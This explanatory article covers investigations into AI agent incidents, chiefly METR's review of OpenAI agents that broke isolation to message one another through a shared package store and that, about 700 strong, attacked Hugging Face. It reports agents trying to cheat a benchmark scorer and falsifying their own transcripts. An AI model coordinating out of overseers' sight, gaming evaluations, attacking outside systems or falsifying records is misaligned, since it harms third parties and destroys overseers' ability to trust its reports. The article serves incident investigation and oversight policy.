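The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work. They had already worked out how to generate the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as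 METR could tell, no such check existed.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had seven agreed questions to answer, and OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the main model involved.

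| | AISI incident | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | AISI | OpenAI |
| Who investigated | AISI, with a parallel study by Anthropic | METR and a Redwood researcher, with a separate report by OpenAI |
| Evidence | Transcripts with the models' full reasoning | About 1,300 such transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| New queries to the main model | Yes | No |
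| What the evidence supports best | Which information and instructions changed the behaviour | What the agents did, in what order, and the reasons they wrote down |

METR had enough evidence to reconstruct how the agents organised themselves, but not to test what would have stopped them. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, so frustration with those tasks is a plausible cause. Testing this would have meant rerunning the same agents with solvable tasks, or comparing cheating rates across all the agents OpenAI had launched. METR could do neither, because it could not query the main model and had transcripts only from agents that had used the message board. The 700 attackers are also closer to one independent case than to 700, because they shared plans and gave one another assignments.

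The transcripts needed checking because agents had looked for ways to falsify them, and some learned to make it appear that they had run a different command. METR found small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, a figure that excludes any the researchers missed. The three researchers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

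More time and data allowed the investigators to correct mistakes. OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clarify how it had assembled the data and once to provide a more complete set. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of the agents' project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

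### Evidence that disappears

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an imaginary case to show how access limits an investigation. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs, prompts and stored documents for tampering, and the model's developer can look for poisoned training data. A regulator that sees only inputs and outputs may have to build an imitation of the system and experiment on that, which supports much less confident conclusions.

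The text a model was given when it made a decision may be lost unless someone saves it, and the developer can replace the model without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. AISI could replay its incident because it had kept the transcript and could still query Mythos 5. An outside auditor with only a screenshot of the résumé screener's decision, and no record of which version made it, could not replay the decision.

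### Who decides what investigators can see

Independence and access can conflict. AISI had excellent access to its incident because it had run the test, but it was also investigating the consequences of its own decisions. Focusing on the model's reasoning could draw attention away from the open internet connection and the faulty prompts. AISI acknowledged both problems and has given METR the transcripts for an independent review.

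METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000 for its analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to the conclusions.

METR also acknowledges that it depends on companies' goodwill and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions but that it stands by its findings. METR's agreement with Anthropic for a separate investigation is more generous. It lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets staff share confidential information.

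These terms were all voluntary. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, and by that description the AISI incident would not have either, since it happened during an evaluation and injured nobody. A reporting duty also does not by itself give outside investigators access to transcripts or the right to query a model.

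A company can also refuse access before anything has gone wrong. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI's October results include 300 runs of that model, but they came too late to influence the decision to release it.
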